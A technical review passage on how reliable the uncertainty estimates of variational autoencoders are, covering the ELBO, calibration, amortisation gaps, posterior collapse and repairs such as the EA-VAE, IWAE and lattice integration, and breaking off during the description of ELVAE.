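# The Reliability of Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Generative Models

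## Latent-variable models and the three kinds of uncertainty in them

A deep generative model uses neural networks to learn from examples how to produce new data of the same sort, such as images, molecules or sensor readings. Many are latent-variable models, which explain each observation x through an unobserved latent variable z that usually has far fewer dimensions than x. Because these models work with probability distributions rather than single answers, they also provide measures of uncertainty about both z and the data they generate. People use these measures to flag unfamiliar inputs or choose the next experiment, but the measures are often wrong, especially in regions where there was no training data.

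An image from MNIST, a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, but nearly every possible combination of pixel values looks like static. Real digits vary in far fewer ways, such as which numeral is drawn, how much it slants and how thick the pen was. A model with a two-dimensional z places every digit on a plane. In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Kingma and Welling (2013) trained such a model on MNIST and showed the image it generates from each point of a regular grid on that plane. Neighbouring points give similar digits, and one numeral gradually changes into another.

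Generation takes two steps. The model draws z from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, usually a Gaussian with mean zero and unit variance in every direction. It then draws x from a distribution p(x|z), whose parameters a neural network called the decoder computes from z. The density that the model gives to an image x adds up the contributions of all the points that could have produced it:

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

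Training the model by maximum likelihood means choosing the decoder's weights so that p(x) is large for the training images, which requires evaluating the integral. It has a closed form for a linear decoder with Gaussian noise, but generally none once the decoder has even one nonlinear hidden layer. If z is two-dimensional, the integral can still be approximated on a grid of 100 × 100 points, which takes 10,000 runs of the decoder after every change to the weights. With 20 latent dimensions, a grid with 100 points per dimension would take 10⁴⁰ runs. Random draws from the prior do little better, because almost all of them decode to something unlike the image in question and add almost nothing to the sum. The same integral is needed to infer which z lie behind a given image, because Bayes' rule, p(z|x) = p(x|z)p(z)/p(x), has p(x) in the denominator.

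### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling avoided computing the integral by adding a second network, the encoder. The two networks together are called a variational autoencoder, or VAE. The encoder takes an image x and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian over z, q(z|x), which approximates the intractable p(z|x). For an image of a 7, the encoder might output the mean (1.0, −0.5) and the standard deviations (0.2, 0.3).

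The algorithm then samples z by drawing standard Gaussian noise ε and setting z = μ + σε, coordinate by coordinate. With ε = (0.5, −1), the sample is z = (1.1, −0.8). Because all the randomness is in ε, z is a smooth function of the encoder's outputs, and training can adjust the encoder through it. The decoder turns z into a distribution over images, with one probability per pixel for black-and-white pixels, or a mean and a variance per pixel for real-valued ones.

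Training raises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation runs over draws of z from q(z|x) and rewards the decoder for giving the original image a high density. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a non-negative measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Here it charges the encoder for moving away from the prior. For Gaussians it has a simple formula, ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), summed over the latent coordinates, and for the image of the 7 it comes to about 2.5. The name "lower bound" comes from an identity:

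log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

Because the divergence on the right cannot be negative, the ELBO never exceeds log p(x). The gap equals the encoder's error in approximating the true posterior. Kingma and Welling trained both networks together on batches of 100 images, and at that batch size one draw of z per image was enough.

### Three quantities that share a name

A phrase like "the VAE's uncertainty" may refer to any of three things, and much confusion in the literature starts there.

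With the weights held fixed, the spread of q(z|x) describes the range of latent points that could have produced a particular image x. A clearly written 1 should get a narrow q(z|x), and a scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 should get a wide one.

The decoder noise variance describes how far real images scatter around the decoder's mean image at a given latent point z. When Miani, Warburg and colleagues (2022) fitted a VAE to MNIST in *Laplacian Autoencoders for Learning Stochastic Representations*, this variance was high along the edges of the pen strokes. That is sensible, since a tiny shift of the pen there turns a white pixel black.

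The weight posterior belongs to the model as a whole. A finite training set does not pin down the decoder. Many settings of the weights θ reproduce the training images about equally well and still disagree about the image at a z where no training example landed. The weight posterior p(θ|D) is the distribution over the settings that remain plausible after seeing the data D. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give the general rule for using it, which is to average the predictions over all plausible weights. For a decoder the rule reads

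p(x|z, D) = ∫ p(x|z, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

and the variance of a single pixel then splits into two parts:

Var(x|z, D) = (average noise variance over the plausible decoders) + (variance of their means)

Suppose three equally plausible decoders predict a pixel's mean brightness as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, each with a noise variance of 0.01. The means have variance 0.06, so the total variance is 0.07. Someone who kept only one decoder would report 0.01.

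Training a standard VAE produces one set of weights. Kingma and Welling estimated the weights by maximum likelihood, or with a mild penalty on large weights, which gives the single most probable setting. They derived a variational treatment of the weights in an appendix but left experiments with it to future work. Because a standard VAE has only one decoder, the part of the variance that comes from disagreement among decoders is zero at every z, however far z is from the data.

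Researchers disagree about which network's weights should have a posterior. *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries* (2024) puts one only on the decoder's weights, arguing that the encoder is a device for fast inference and not part of the model. *Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* (2023) instead attributes the missing uncertainty in its VAE to the encoder, and samples encoder weights with dropout, which randomly switches off units. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put distributions over the weights of both networks, while granting that a distribution over encoders "might appear odd conceptually". The decoder-only view is right by definition, since one could discard the encoder, compute p(z|x) by slow sampling, and still have the same generative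 model. But an autonomous vehicle that steers by the encoder's output inherits the encoder's mistakes on unfamiliar images, which a posterior over decoder weights does not account for.

### Aleatoric and epistemic

Researchers commonly distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it. In a VAE, the decoder noise variance usually counts as aleatoric and the weight posterior as epistemic.

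Papers disagree on whether the spread of q(z|x) is epistemic or aleatoric. *I Know What I Don't Know* (2026), which uses VAEs to weigh several pieces of evidence, labels it epistemic. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Complementary Latent Health Indicator for Remaining Useful Life* (2025), on predicting the wear of jet engines, labels it aleatoric and gets its epistemic part from dropout. Uncertainty about whether a particular scrawl is a 4 or a 9 looks aleatoric because more training images would not settle it, but it also looks epistemic because a second sample from the same writer might. Evidence from trained networks leans towards the aleatoric reading. In *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (2024), an image encoder trained with a contrastive method, not as a VAE, learned uncertainties that rose with disagreement among some 50 human annotators per image, and also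 when images were cropped to remove information. *ELVAE* (2026), which proposes a VAE variant, argues that the encoder's variance combines uncertainty about where the centre of q(z|x) should lie with variability around a given centre. Two images can therefore have the same total spread even if the model is much more certain about the centre for one than for the other.

Even the decoder noise variance is not purely aleatoric. The network fits it to the average squared distance between the data and the predicted mean, which includes the mean's error as well as the noise. If the true noise variance of a pixel is 0.01 and the decoder's mean is off by 0.2, the best-fitting variance is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) uses this fact to recover the noise variance. It trains one VAE on clean images and another on the same images plus artificial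 noise, then subtracts the first learned variance from the second. The method needs a clean copy of the data, which few applications have.

Part of the trouble is that the labels for kinds of uncertainty are ambiguous. A coin toss is the textbook case of chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the outcome better than by guessing. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses this example to argue that the distinction between chance and lack of knowledge is unambiguous only within a chosen model. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, found that the established definitions contradict one another even in a setting far simpler than a VAE, where training leaves a learner with two equally plausible models for a yes-or-no question, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no".

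- A common formula takes the entropy of the averaged prediction (one bit) and subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions (zero). The result, one bit, is the largest possible epistemic uncertainty.
- A rival school counts how many models remain plausible. Only two do, so the epistemic uncertainty is close to its minimum.
- For a school that measures distance from the training data, the example has no answer until someone specifies where the data lie.

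Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) similarly conclude in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers want to talk about more than two quantities but have only two words. The estimates also overlap in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments on image classifiers in which the "aleatoric" and "epistemic" estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they carried nearly the same information. The labels remain useful for asking whether more data would help, but otherwise it is safer to name the quantity itself, whether encoder spread, decoder noise variance or weight posterior.

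### Calibration, coverage and expected calibration error

An uncertainty estimate of any kind is good only if it agrees with what happens. Probabilities are calibrated if each one matches how often the event occurs. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster, in which it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. If a digit classifier gives its chosen digit a probability of 0.7 on each of ten images, it should be right on about seven of them. If it is right on only four, it is overconfident.

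For continuous quantities such as z or a pixel's brightness, the estimate is an interval or a region. The matching test is coverage, the share of cases in which the region contains the true value. With 200 simulated images, for which the experimenter knows the true z, 95% intervals for one latent coordinate should contain the true value about 190 times. If the encoder's standard deviation is half of what it should be, the intervals extend only 0.98 true standard deviations to either side and cover about 67% of cases, or some 135 of the 200. Outside simulations nobody knows the true z, so the encoder's uncertainty is much harder to check than the decoder's.

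Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the calibration of a classifier into one number. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (|B|/n) · |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

where |B| is the number of cases in bin B and n the total. Pavlovic works through nine images of cats, dogs and toads with five bins of equal width, two of which stay empty.

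| Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.50 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.67 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.104. Perfect calibration would give 0.

A low ECE is weaker evidence of reliable probabilities than it looks, because ECE is an average. In Pavlovic's extreme example, seven of ten images show a cat, and a model that answers "cat, 0.7" every time has an ECE of 0, although it has learned nothing about any single image. Errors can also cancel within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. If a bin holds 100 predictions of 0.7 and the model is right on all of one half and 40% of the other, the bin's accuracy is 70% and its gap is zero, but every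 probability is off by 0.3. A common supplement is the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which an average can hide. It is 0.2 in the nine-image example, about twice the ECE, but it would not catch errors that cancel within a single bin.

Coverage has the same weakness, and it matters more for generative models. Suppose that 90 of 100 test points lie near the training data and 10 lie far away, and that a model's 90% intervals contain the true value for all of the near points and none of the far ones. Overall coverage is 90%, as stated, but the intervals are too wide near the training data and always miss far from it, where someone would want to consult them. A test set that resembles the training set will rarely reveal this because it contains few far points.

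VAEs have estimated uncertainty poorly. Miani and colleagues, who built the Laplacian autoencoder to supply the missing weight posterior, wrote that established methods such as the VAE give "none or poorly calibrated uncertainty estimates". In their two-dimensional MNIST model, the decoder's variance was smallest far from the data, where it should have been large. Hauberg (2018), in *Only Bayes should learn a manifold*, a study of distances in latent space, had already judged that deep generative models estimate uncertainty poorly, and left largely open how to obtain principled estimates with neural decoders. The difficulty arises because training constrains a network only where there are data. Elsewhere the network extrapolates, and the variance it computes is as arbitrary as the mean. Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, avoid this problem by deriving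 their uncertainty from distances to the data, but exact computation with them becomes much more demanding as the data grow. No general method for neural decoders is yet both reliable and computationally practical. In August 2026, *ELVAE*, whose encoder outputs a distribution over means and variances instead of a single pair, still cautioned that uncertainty obtained in this way "is not automatically trustworthy".

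## The encoder's uncertainty about the latent variable

The spread of the encoder's Gaussian q(z|x) is hard to check because the exact posterior p(z|x) is intractable with a neural decoder. With a linear decoder, the exact posterior has a simple formula, and several of the errors that affect neural VAEs already appear and can be worked out by hand.

### A case with an exact answer

Suppose that z is a single number with a standard Gaussian prior, and that

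x = wz + noise

where the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². Bayes' rule gives a Gaussian posterior for z with mean wx/(w² + σ²) and

posterior variance = 1 / (1 + w²/σ²)

The 1 in the denominator comes from the prior. The observation adds w²/σ², which grows with the effect of z on x and shrinks as the noise grows. If w = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the variance is 1/5 = 0.2. In an image, every pixel contributes its own w²/σ², so posteriors for images tend to be narrow. *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (Lucas, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) gives the matrix version for many latent variables and many pixels. Statisticians call this model probabilistic principal component analysis.

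The formula is accurate only if σ² is correct. If the true value is 0.25 and the model uses a different one, its interval for z has the wrong width and a slightly wrong centre, because the posterior mean also depends on σ².

| σ² in the model | Posterior variance | Actual coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 57% |
| 0.25 (correct) | 0.20 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 99% |

If a model's noise variance σ² is too low, every fluctuation in x counts as information about z, and if it is too high, real information is lost. Poorly set noise levels are common because many public VAE implementations fix σ² at 1, as Lucas and colleagues observe, although it can also be learned or tuned.

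The formula for the variance does not include the observation x, so a bright image and a nearly blank one leave the same uncertainty about z. This is correct as long as the model is true.

### Why a factorised Gaussian comes out too narrow

The encoder usually outputs a factorised Gaussian, which cannot represent the correlations between latent coordinates that exact posteriors often have. If an image depends mainly on the difference between z₁ and z₂, observing it constrains the difference more than the sum, so z₁ and z₂ are positively correlated in the exact posterior.

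Take an exact posterior in which both variables have variance 1 and their correlation ρ is 0.9. For a fixed decoder, raising the ELBO means lowering the divergence from q(z|x) to this posterior. If q has the correct mean and variance s in both coordinates, the divergence is

KL = ½ [ 2s/(1 − ρ²) − 2 log s − 2 + log(1 − ρ²) ]

and it is smallest at s = 1 − ρ² = 0.19. The fitted standard deviation is therefore 0.44 instead of 1. A nominal 95% interval for z₁ reaches 0.85 to either side and contains the true value about 61% of the time. At a correlation of 0.99 the fitted variance drops to 0.02 and the coverage to about 22%.

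The shrinkage follows from the direction of the divergence, which averages over draws from q and so is large when q places draws where the exact posterior has almost no density. With variance 1 in each coordinate, q would regularly produce points such as (1, −1), where the exact density is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, of its peak. The divergence would be 3.4 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) with the correct variances, against 0.8 nats for the narrow fit. The fitted variance of 0.19 is the variance that z₁ would have if z₂ were known, so it omits exactly the part of the uncertainty that the two variables share.

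In a trained VAE the decoder is not fixed, which reduces the problem. A linear decoder can rotate the latent axes without changing p(x), and a suitable rotation removes the correlations. Lucas and colleagues proved that at the best ELBO of a linear VAE, the columns of the decoder are the scaled principal components of the data, and there the factorised posterior is exact. But the rotation makes the coordinates harder to interpret. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020) showed in *Failure Modes of Variational Autoencoders and Their Effects on Downstream Tasks* that if the real factors behind the data have correlated posteriors, the ELBO is higher for a decoder that mixes them.

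Neural decoders adapt to their encoders in a similar way. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) trained one VAE on MNIST with a factorised encoder and another with a much more flexible one, then fitted the best possible factorised Gaussian to individual training images under each decoder. The gap between this Gaussian and the exact posterior was 1.4 nats for the decoder trained with the factorised encoder and 24.6 nats for the other. Textbook examples of shrinkage therefore overstate the problem for a VAE trained in the usual way, but they do apply to anyone who fits a factorised Gaussian to a decoder that wasn't trained with one.

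### The amortisation gap

So far the encoder has output the best Gaussian available for each image. A real encoder is one network that serves all images, and it can miss the best Gaussian even when that Gaussian would fit well. Spreading the cost of inference over a data set in this way goes by the name of amortisation. Cremer and colleagues split the encoder's total shortfall into two parts:

log p(x) − ELBO(x) = approximation gap + amortisation gap

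The approximation gap is the loss that remains after optimising a separate mean and variance for each image, and it reflects the limits of the Gaussian shape. The amortisation gap is the further loss from using the encoder's output instead. The study measured both gaps by estimating log p(x) with slow sampling methods that do not depend on the encoder. It used 1,000 training images for each of the two simpler data sets and 100 for the hardest, CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs that it reduced to one bit per colour channel.

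| Data set (factorised encoder) | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.4 nats | 1.3 nats |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 3.1 nats | 4.2 nats |
| CIFAR-10, one bit per channel | 14.8 nats | 37.5 nats |

The share due to amortisation was larger on harder data. A loss in nats gives a sense of the size of the encoder's error, but not whether its Gaussian is too narrow or in the wrong place. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with the right width but the wrong mean, a loss of 1.3 nats means the mean is off by 1.6 standard deviations. In these models the loss is spread over 50 coordinates, so each is off by less. In an MNIST model with two latent dimensions, the encoder's output barely overlapped with the exact posterior for one of the four training images plotted.

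A larger encoder reduces the amortisation gap on the training images. On Fashion-MNIST, going from 200 to 500 hidden units cut it from 4.2 to 3.1 nats. On held-out images the benefit can reverse, because the encoder overfits more than the decoder does. In another Fashion-MNIST comparison, a model with a larger encoder and a model with a more flexible posterior reached a similar log p(x) on validation images, but the larger encoder had a much worse ELBO. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an over-expressive encoder harms generalisation, and that restricting its capacity can keep both networks from overfitting. This is compatible with the smaller gap on training images, because the argument concerns new data. The held-out gap matters more for uncertainty estimates, which are needed for new images. Optimising q(z|x) separately for each new image takes longer but avoids the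 amortisation gap, leaving only the approximation gap.

### Posterior collapse

An encoder's distribution q(z|x) can also be too wide, and in the extreme case it equals the prior for every image. This is called posterior collapse, and it usually affects only some latent coordinates. Lucas and colleagues count a coordinate as collapsed if its divergence from the prior is below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images.

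A coordinate can collapse even when inference is exact. If w = 0 in the linear model, z has no effect on x, the exact posterior variance is 1, and an encoder that outputs the prior is perfectly calibrated, but its output is useless because it contains no information about x. There are several explanations for why training so often produces a decoder that ignores part of its latent space.

Researchers have traditionally attributed posterior collapse to the KL term of the ELBO, which directly rewards the encoder for staying near the prior. Many remedies therefore give that term a small weight early in training and raise it later. He and colleagues argue instead that the encoder lags behind the exact posterior early in training, so the decoder learns to ignore the latent variable.

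Lucas and colleagues found that collapse can happen without either cause, in a linear model whose exact likelihood is maximised with no encoder and no KL term. If the data have variance λ along some direction, the solution that represents this direction has squared weight λ − σ² and posterior variance σ²/λ. With λ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.1, the posterior variance is 0.2. With σ² fixed at 1, no such solution exists because the noise variance exceeds λ, so the weight stays at zero and the posterior equals the prior. They also proved that, for a linear VAE, the ELBO adds no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood, so the KL term does not cause the collapse in this case. Learning σ² prevents this collapse in the linear model, since σ² can then shrink while the weight grows.

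Their experiments on neural VAEs bear this out in part. Each MNIST model had 200 latent coordinates.

| σ², fixed or at the start | Collapsed, σ² fixed | Collapsed, σ² learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 1 | 27% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 23% |

A large fixed σ² produced collapse, as the linear theory predicts. But the starting value still mattered when the model learned σ², which the theory does not predict. This suggests that neural VAEs can get stuck in ways that linear ones do not. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, a larger σ² did not always produce more collapse, with 3% of coordinates collapsed at a fixed σ² of 1 and 33% at 0.1. Less collapse is not always better, since the MNIST model with the highest ELBO had 48% of its coordinates collapsed, and the models with none had far lower ELBOs. Lucas and colleagues also found that when the KL term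 is phased in, a common remedy, the posterior typically collapses again once ordinary training resumes.

*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) attributes collapse to the generative model itself. It proves that collapse occurs if and only if the latent variable is non-identifiable, meaning that the data are equally probable under all its values. For exact collapse, the equivalence follows from Bayes' rule, since the posterior equals the prior whenever the likelihood does not vary with z. The paper proposes a class of decoders whose latent variables are identifiable by construction, which reduced collapse on synthetic and real data with the ordinary ELBO. This is compatible with the account of Lucas and colleagues, who explain how training arrives at a decoder that ignores z, while the identifiability result describes the resulting decoder. The KL term may still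 do harm in nonlinear models, where the proof about local maxima no longer holds.

### When the best ELBO belongs to the wrong model

Better optimisation would cure a bad local maximum. Yacoby and colleagues studied cases in which the global maximum of the ELBO is itself the problem. Averaged over the data, and up to a constant, the negative ELBO is the sum of two errors:

(divergence of the model's p(x) from the data) + (average divergence of q(z|x) from the exact posterior)

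The true decoder has zero error on the data, but a factorised Gaussian may fit its posteriors badly, which lowers the ELBO by, say, 1 nat. Another decoder might lose 0.2 nats by being slightly wrong about the data and 0.3 nats from approximating its simpler posteriors. It loses less in total, so it gets the better ELBO. Their theorem gives two conditions under which the global optimum must misrepresent the data. First, the exact posteriors must be hard to approximate for a large share of the data, and the resulting loss must exceed what an alternative decoder would lose in fit. Second, there must be no decoder that has simpler posteriors and also fits the data perfectly.

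They tested the conditions on small synthetic examples, starting half of the training runs from the true decoder to rule out poor optimization as the cause of a bad result. In one example a single latent variable traces a curve shaped like a figure 8. Where the curve crosses itself, distant values of z decode to nearly the same point, so the exact posterior has several peaks. Every continuous way of tracing the curve has this problem, and the VAE learned a distorted curve. In another example the curve is a circle, which has this problem only where its two ends meet, and the VAE learned it well. In a third, based on the absolute-value function, the posteriors under the true decoder were complicated, but another decoder fitted the data equally well with simple posteriors, and training found it. They argue that real data should cause problems when a manifold folds back to within about two noise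 standard deviations of itself, or when thin bridges join dense clusters, but they did not test this on real images.

The same mechanism distorts the choice of σ². The best-fitting σ² absorbs errors in the decoder's mean, and it also depends on the encoder, because the ELBO averages the squared error over draws of z from q(z|x). If q is wrong, σ² is generally wrong too, even with a perfect decoder. On synthetic data with a true σ² of 0.01, recomputing σ² after training gave 0.014, and learning it during training gave 0.020. In the linear model with w = 1, doubling σ² from 0.01 to 0.02 nearly doubles the exact posterior variance. Overestimating σ² widens the posterior while the factorised Gaussian narrows it, and the two effects need not cancel.

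The ELBO was also higher for models with too many latent dimensions. Yacoby and colleagues placed the figure-8 data in five dimensions and trained VAEs with one, two and three latent variables. The correct number is one, but the test ELBOs were 0.127, 0.260 and 0.234. The ELBO was also higher with too many dimensions on a second dataset, made of clusters, though the differences were no larger than the spread between runs. With a spare latent variable, the model can represent noise as if it were signal, use a smaller σ² and obtain simpler posteriors. On the figure-8 data, the average information that each coordinate carried about x fell by almost half between one and three dimensions. The encoder of such a model can be precise about coordinates that describe only noise. The model also denoises poorly, so passing a tampered image through the VAE to clean it leaves much of the tampering in place.

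### Weaker evidence should widen the posterior

Coverage cannot be measured without the true z, but a weaker test is still possible. The posterior should widen as an image becomes less informative, and should equal the prior when the image contains no information. Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024) applied this test in *Remedying Uncertainty Representations in Visual Inference Through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders* and found that standard VAEs fail it.

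They first tested the effect of contrast on a VAE with 1,800 latent variables and a linear decoder, trained on 40 × 40 patches of natural photographs. As contrast increased, the posterior means correctly moved away from zero. But the posterior variance did not fall, and at very low contrast it did not return to the variance of the prior.

In the linear case with a Gaussian prior, the posterior variance does not depend on x, which explains the failure. A blank patch gets a posterior centred on zero and as narrow as the one for a sharp patch. The blank patch therefore counts as strong evidence that every latent feature is absent, when it should count as almost none. The fault lies in the generative model, which cannot represent the possibility that the features are present but the patch is too faint to show them, so a better encoder would only approximate the wrong posterior more closely.

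Catoni and colleagues added that possibility. In their Explaining-Away VAE, or EA-VAE, one latent variable becomes a positive number s that multiplies the decoder's whole output, so that the mean image is s·f(z) instead of f(z). The encoder infers s together with z. For a linear decoder with a Gaussian prior, and treating s as known, the best posterior variance of latent coordinate j is

σⱼ² = 1 / (1 + s²vⱼ/σ²)

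where vⱼ is the squared length of the decoder's column for that coordinate. If vⱼ/σ² = 24, the variance is 0.04 at s = 1, about 0.5 at s = 0.2, and 1 at s = 0. A faint image now has a second explanation, a small s, and under that explanation z could be almost anything. The name comes from this effect, in which one cause accounts for the evidence and so weakens the case for another.

On the photographs, the EA-VAE's posterior variance decreased as contrast increased, and it levelled off at the prior's variance when contrast was below the pixel noise. The inferred s rose steadily with contrast. The total number of latent variables stayed the same, and training took 67 hours instead of 62. Three different distributions for s gave similar results. In a small standard VAE of digits with artificially varied contrast, images of equal contrast lay roughly on a sphere in the three-dimensional latent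 space, so distance from the origin encoded contrast and the latent variables mixed contrast with content.

#### Corruption and ambiguity

Catoni and colleagues next tested images that had lost information in other ways. They trained both models on a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, then blurred the test images or added pixel noise. The EA-VAE's uncertainty rose with either kind of damage, but the standard VAE's hardly changed, even when the X-ray was no longer recognisable.

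They also averaged all the MNIST images into one blur that shows no digit. Uncertainty here is the posterior standard deviation averaged over the latent coordinates, and the prior's value is 1. The standard VAE gave the blur an uncertainty of 0.17, in the middle of its range for real digits. The EA-VAE gave it 0.36, higher than for almost every real digit but still far below the prior. The advantage was smaller with chest X-rays, whose average still looks much like an X-ray. Under the EA-VAE, 12% of real images had a higher uncertainty than the average image, compared with 33% under the VAE.

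To test uncertainty on ambiguous images, they decoded a typical example of each digit and blended pairs of them pixel by pixel. Uncertainty should peak near the middle of the blend, where the image could be either digit. The standard VAE's uncertainty peaked there for 14 of the 45 pairs, and the EA-VAE's did for 44. They also trained a classifier on samples from each model's posterior, and its predictions for blended digits were more spread out with the EA-VAE.

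Contrast may explain more of these results than the variety of tests suggests. Blurring an image lowers its contrast, and so does averaging or blending two digits, because a stroke present in only one of them turns grey. A variable that tracks contrast would respond to all three changes even if it carried no information about which digits are ambiguous.

#### Unfamiliar images

Catoni and colleagues' out-of-distribution tests are better evidence, because one of them preserves the distribution of brightness at every pixel. They shuffled pixels between images, keeping each pixel at its location, which destroys the strokes. A standard VAE trained on MNIST reconstructed these images, and images from other data sets, as something like digits, with no increase in uncertainty. The EA-VAE's uncertainty did increase.

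Their derivation for a linear decoder explains why. When s is large enough for the signal to dominate the noise, it satisfies approximately

s²(D + log s) ∝ ‖x‖² cos²(x, x̂)

where D is the number of latent variables and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The first factor on the right measures contrast, and the second how much of the image the decoder can reproduce. If half of an image's squared length lies outside what the decoder can produce, the right-hand side halves, s falls by roughly 30%, and the posterior widens. Nothing of the kind can happen in a standard linear VAE.

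The benefit depended on the datasets. When the training data were chest X-rays and the test data natural photographs, the EA-VAE again did better. When the test data were digits or clothing, the two models fared about equally, and neither model's uncertainty came close to the prior's. The two designs also differed little when trained on natural photographs. In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, both models were trained on features of baseball players. The EA-VAE separated objects such as desks and clocks from the training class more clearly than the VAE did, and it treated grooms as more similar to the players. Both models gave scuba divers even higher uncertainty than the objects, presumably because of the underwater scenes.

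Two other common methods did not help. Drawing 5, 10 or 50 samples per image in training did not fix the failure with contrast. Monte Carlo dropout in the encoder, at rates of 0.2 and 0.5, did not fix the failures on the average image, the blends and the unfamiliar data. Both results fit the diagnosis that the generative model was at fault. However, all of the evidence concerns the direction in which uncertainty changes. An encoder could pass all of these tests and still have 95% intervals that contain the true z half the time. Checking that requires simulated data with a known z.

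### What the repairs can fix

Richer posteriors are meant to reduce the approximation gap. A normalizing flow passes a Gaussian draw through a series of invertible transformations, which can produce correlated or many-peaked distributions while keeping the density computable. To isolate the effect, Cremer and colleagues froze a trained MNIST decoder and fitted new, deliberately weak encoders with no hidden layers. Replacing the factorised Gaussian with a flow cut the approximation gap from 1.9 to 0.4 nats and the amortisation gap from 43 to 13. Most of the gain thus came from the flow's extra parameters, which made the encoder more capable, and the same may be true of some published improvements credited to flexible posteriors.

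*Predictive Uncertainty Through Quantization* (Veeling, van den Berg and Welling, 2018) uses another method to make the distribution over the latent variables more flexible. It divides the range of each latent variable into a small number of bins and lets the network assign a probability to each, so the distribution can have several peaks. On Fashion-MNIST, with a guaranteed error rate of at most 1%, the resulting classifier could classify 58% of the test images, compared with 34% for a similar network with Gaussian latent variables and 57% for a network with dropout, a standard baseline. The paper tested the method on classifiers and left VAEs to later work.

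Importance weighting changes the training objective. An importance-weighted autoencoder, or IWAE, draws k values of z from the encoder for each image and maximises

log [ (1/k) Σ p(x|zᵢ)p(zᵢ)/q(zᵢ|x) ]

which is the ELBO at k = 1 and approaches log p(x) as k grows. The pressure towards simple posteriors weakens, and in the experiments of Yacoby and colleagues the IWAE learned the figure-8 data better than the VAE and gave the best score to the correct number of latent dimensions. Even 20 samples did not recover the curve perfectly. When labels were available for only some of the data, the IWAE overfitted and did no better overall than the VAE.

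The IWAE has another drawback as a source of uncertainty estimates. Increasing k improves the distribution obtained by reweighting the draws, but the Gaussian that the encoder outputs is only a proposal, so its spread is no longer meant to represent the uncertainty about the latent variable. A larger k can even make the encoder harder to train, because the gradient signal for its weights shrinks faster than the noise.

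A model with very few latent dimensions can do without an encoder. *Quasi Monte Carlo Methods Enable Extremely Low-Dimensional Deep Generative Models* (Martinez and Williams, 2026) covers the latent space with an evenly spaced lattice of points, shifts the lattice at random for every batch, and estimates p(x) by averaging p(x|z) over the lattice points. With a uniform prior, Bayes' rule gives the posterior directly, as the values of p(x|z) at those points divided by their sum. This posterior can have any shape the lattice can resolve.

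They used the same integration, with 6,724 points, to check ordinary two-dimensional VAEs and IWAEs. The training bounds of both were loose, and the encoder's ellipse often missed the region where the posterior lay. Models trained on the lattice had higher likelihoods than both on MNIST, CelebA and a library of zebra finch song. Using the accurate integral after training did not close the gap, so the poor encoder had also damaged the decoder, much as Yacoby and colleagues' analysis would suggest.

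The method needs relatively few decoder runs because all the images in a batch share one lattice. With 1,000 points and 128 images, the decoder runs 1,000 times, whereas an IWAE with as many samples per image would need 128,000 runs. However, the number of points needed for a given density grows exponentially with the number of latent dimensions. A lattice of 1,000 points in two dimensions has about 32 per side, and the same density in ten dimensions would take about 10¹⁵ points. Martinez and Williams recommend the method for one to three dimensions, and on detailed images such as faces, VAEs with more latent variables often did better. If the posterior is much narrower than the lattice spacing, nearly all its weight falls on one point, and its estimated spread is close to zero whatever its real width. The posterior's accuracy is also limited by the decoder and the σ² that define it.

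The last repair is the evidential encoder. For its distribution over means and variances, *ELVAE* uses a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which the encoder specifies with four numbers per latent coordinate, γ, ν, α and β. The two parts of the encoder's variance are then:

variability around a given centre = β/(α − 1)

uncertainty about the centre = β/(ν(α − 1))

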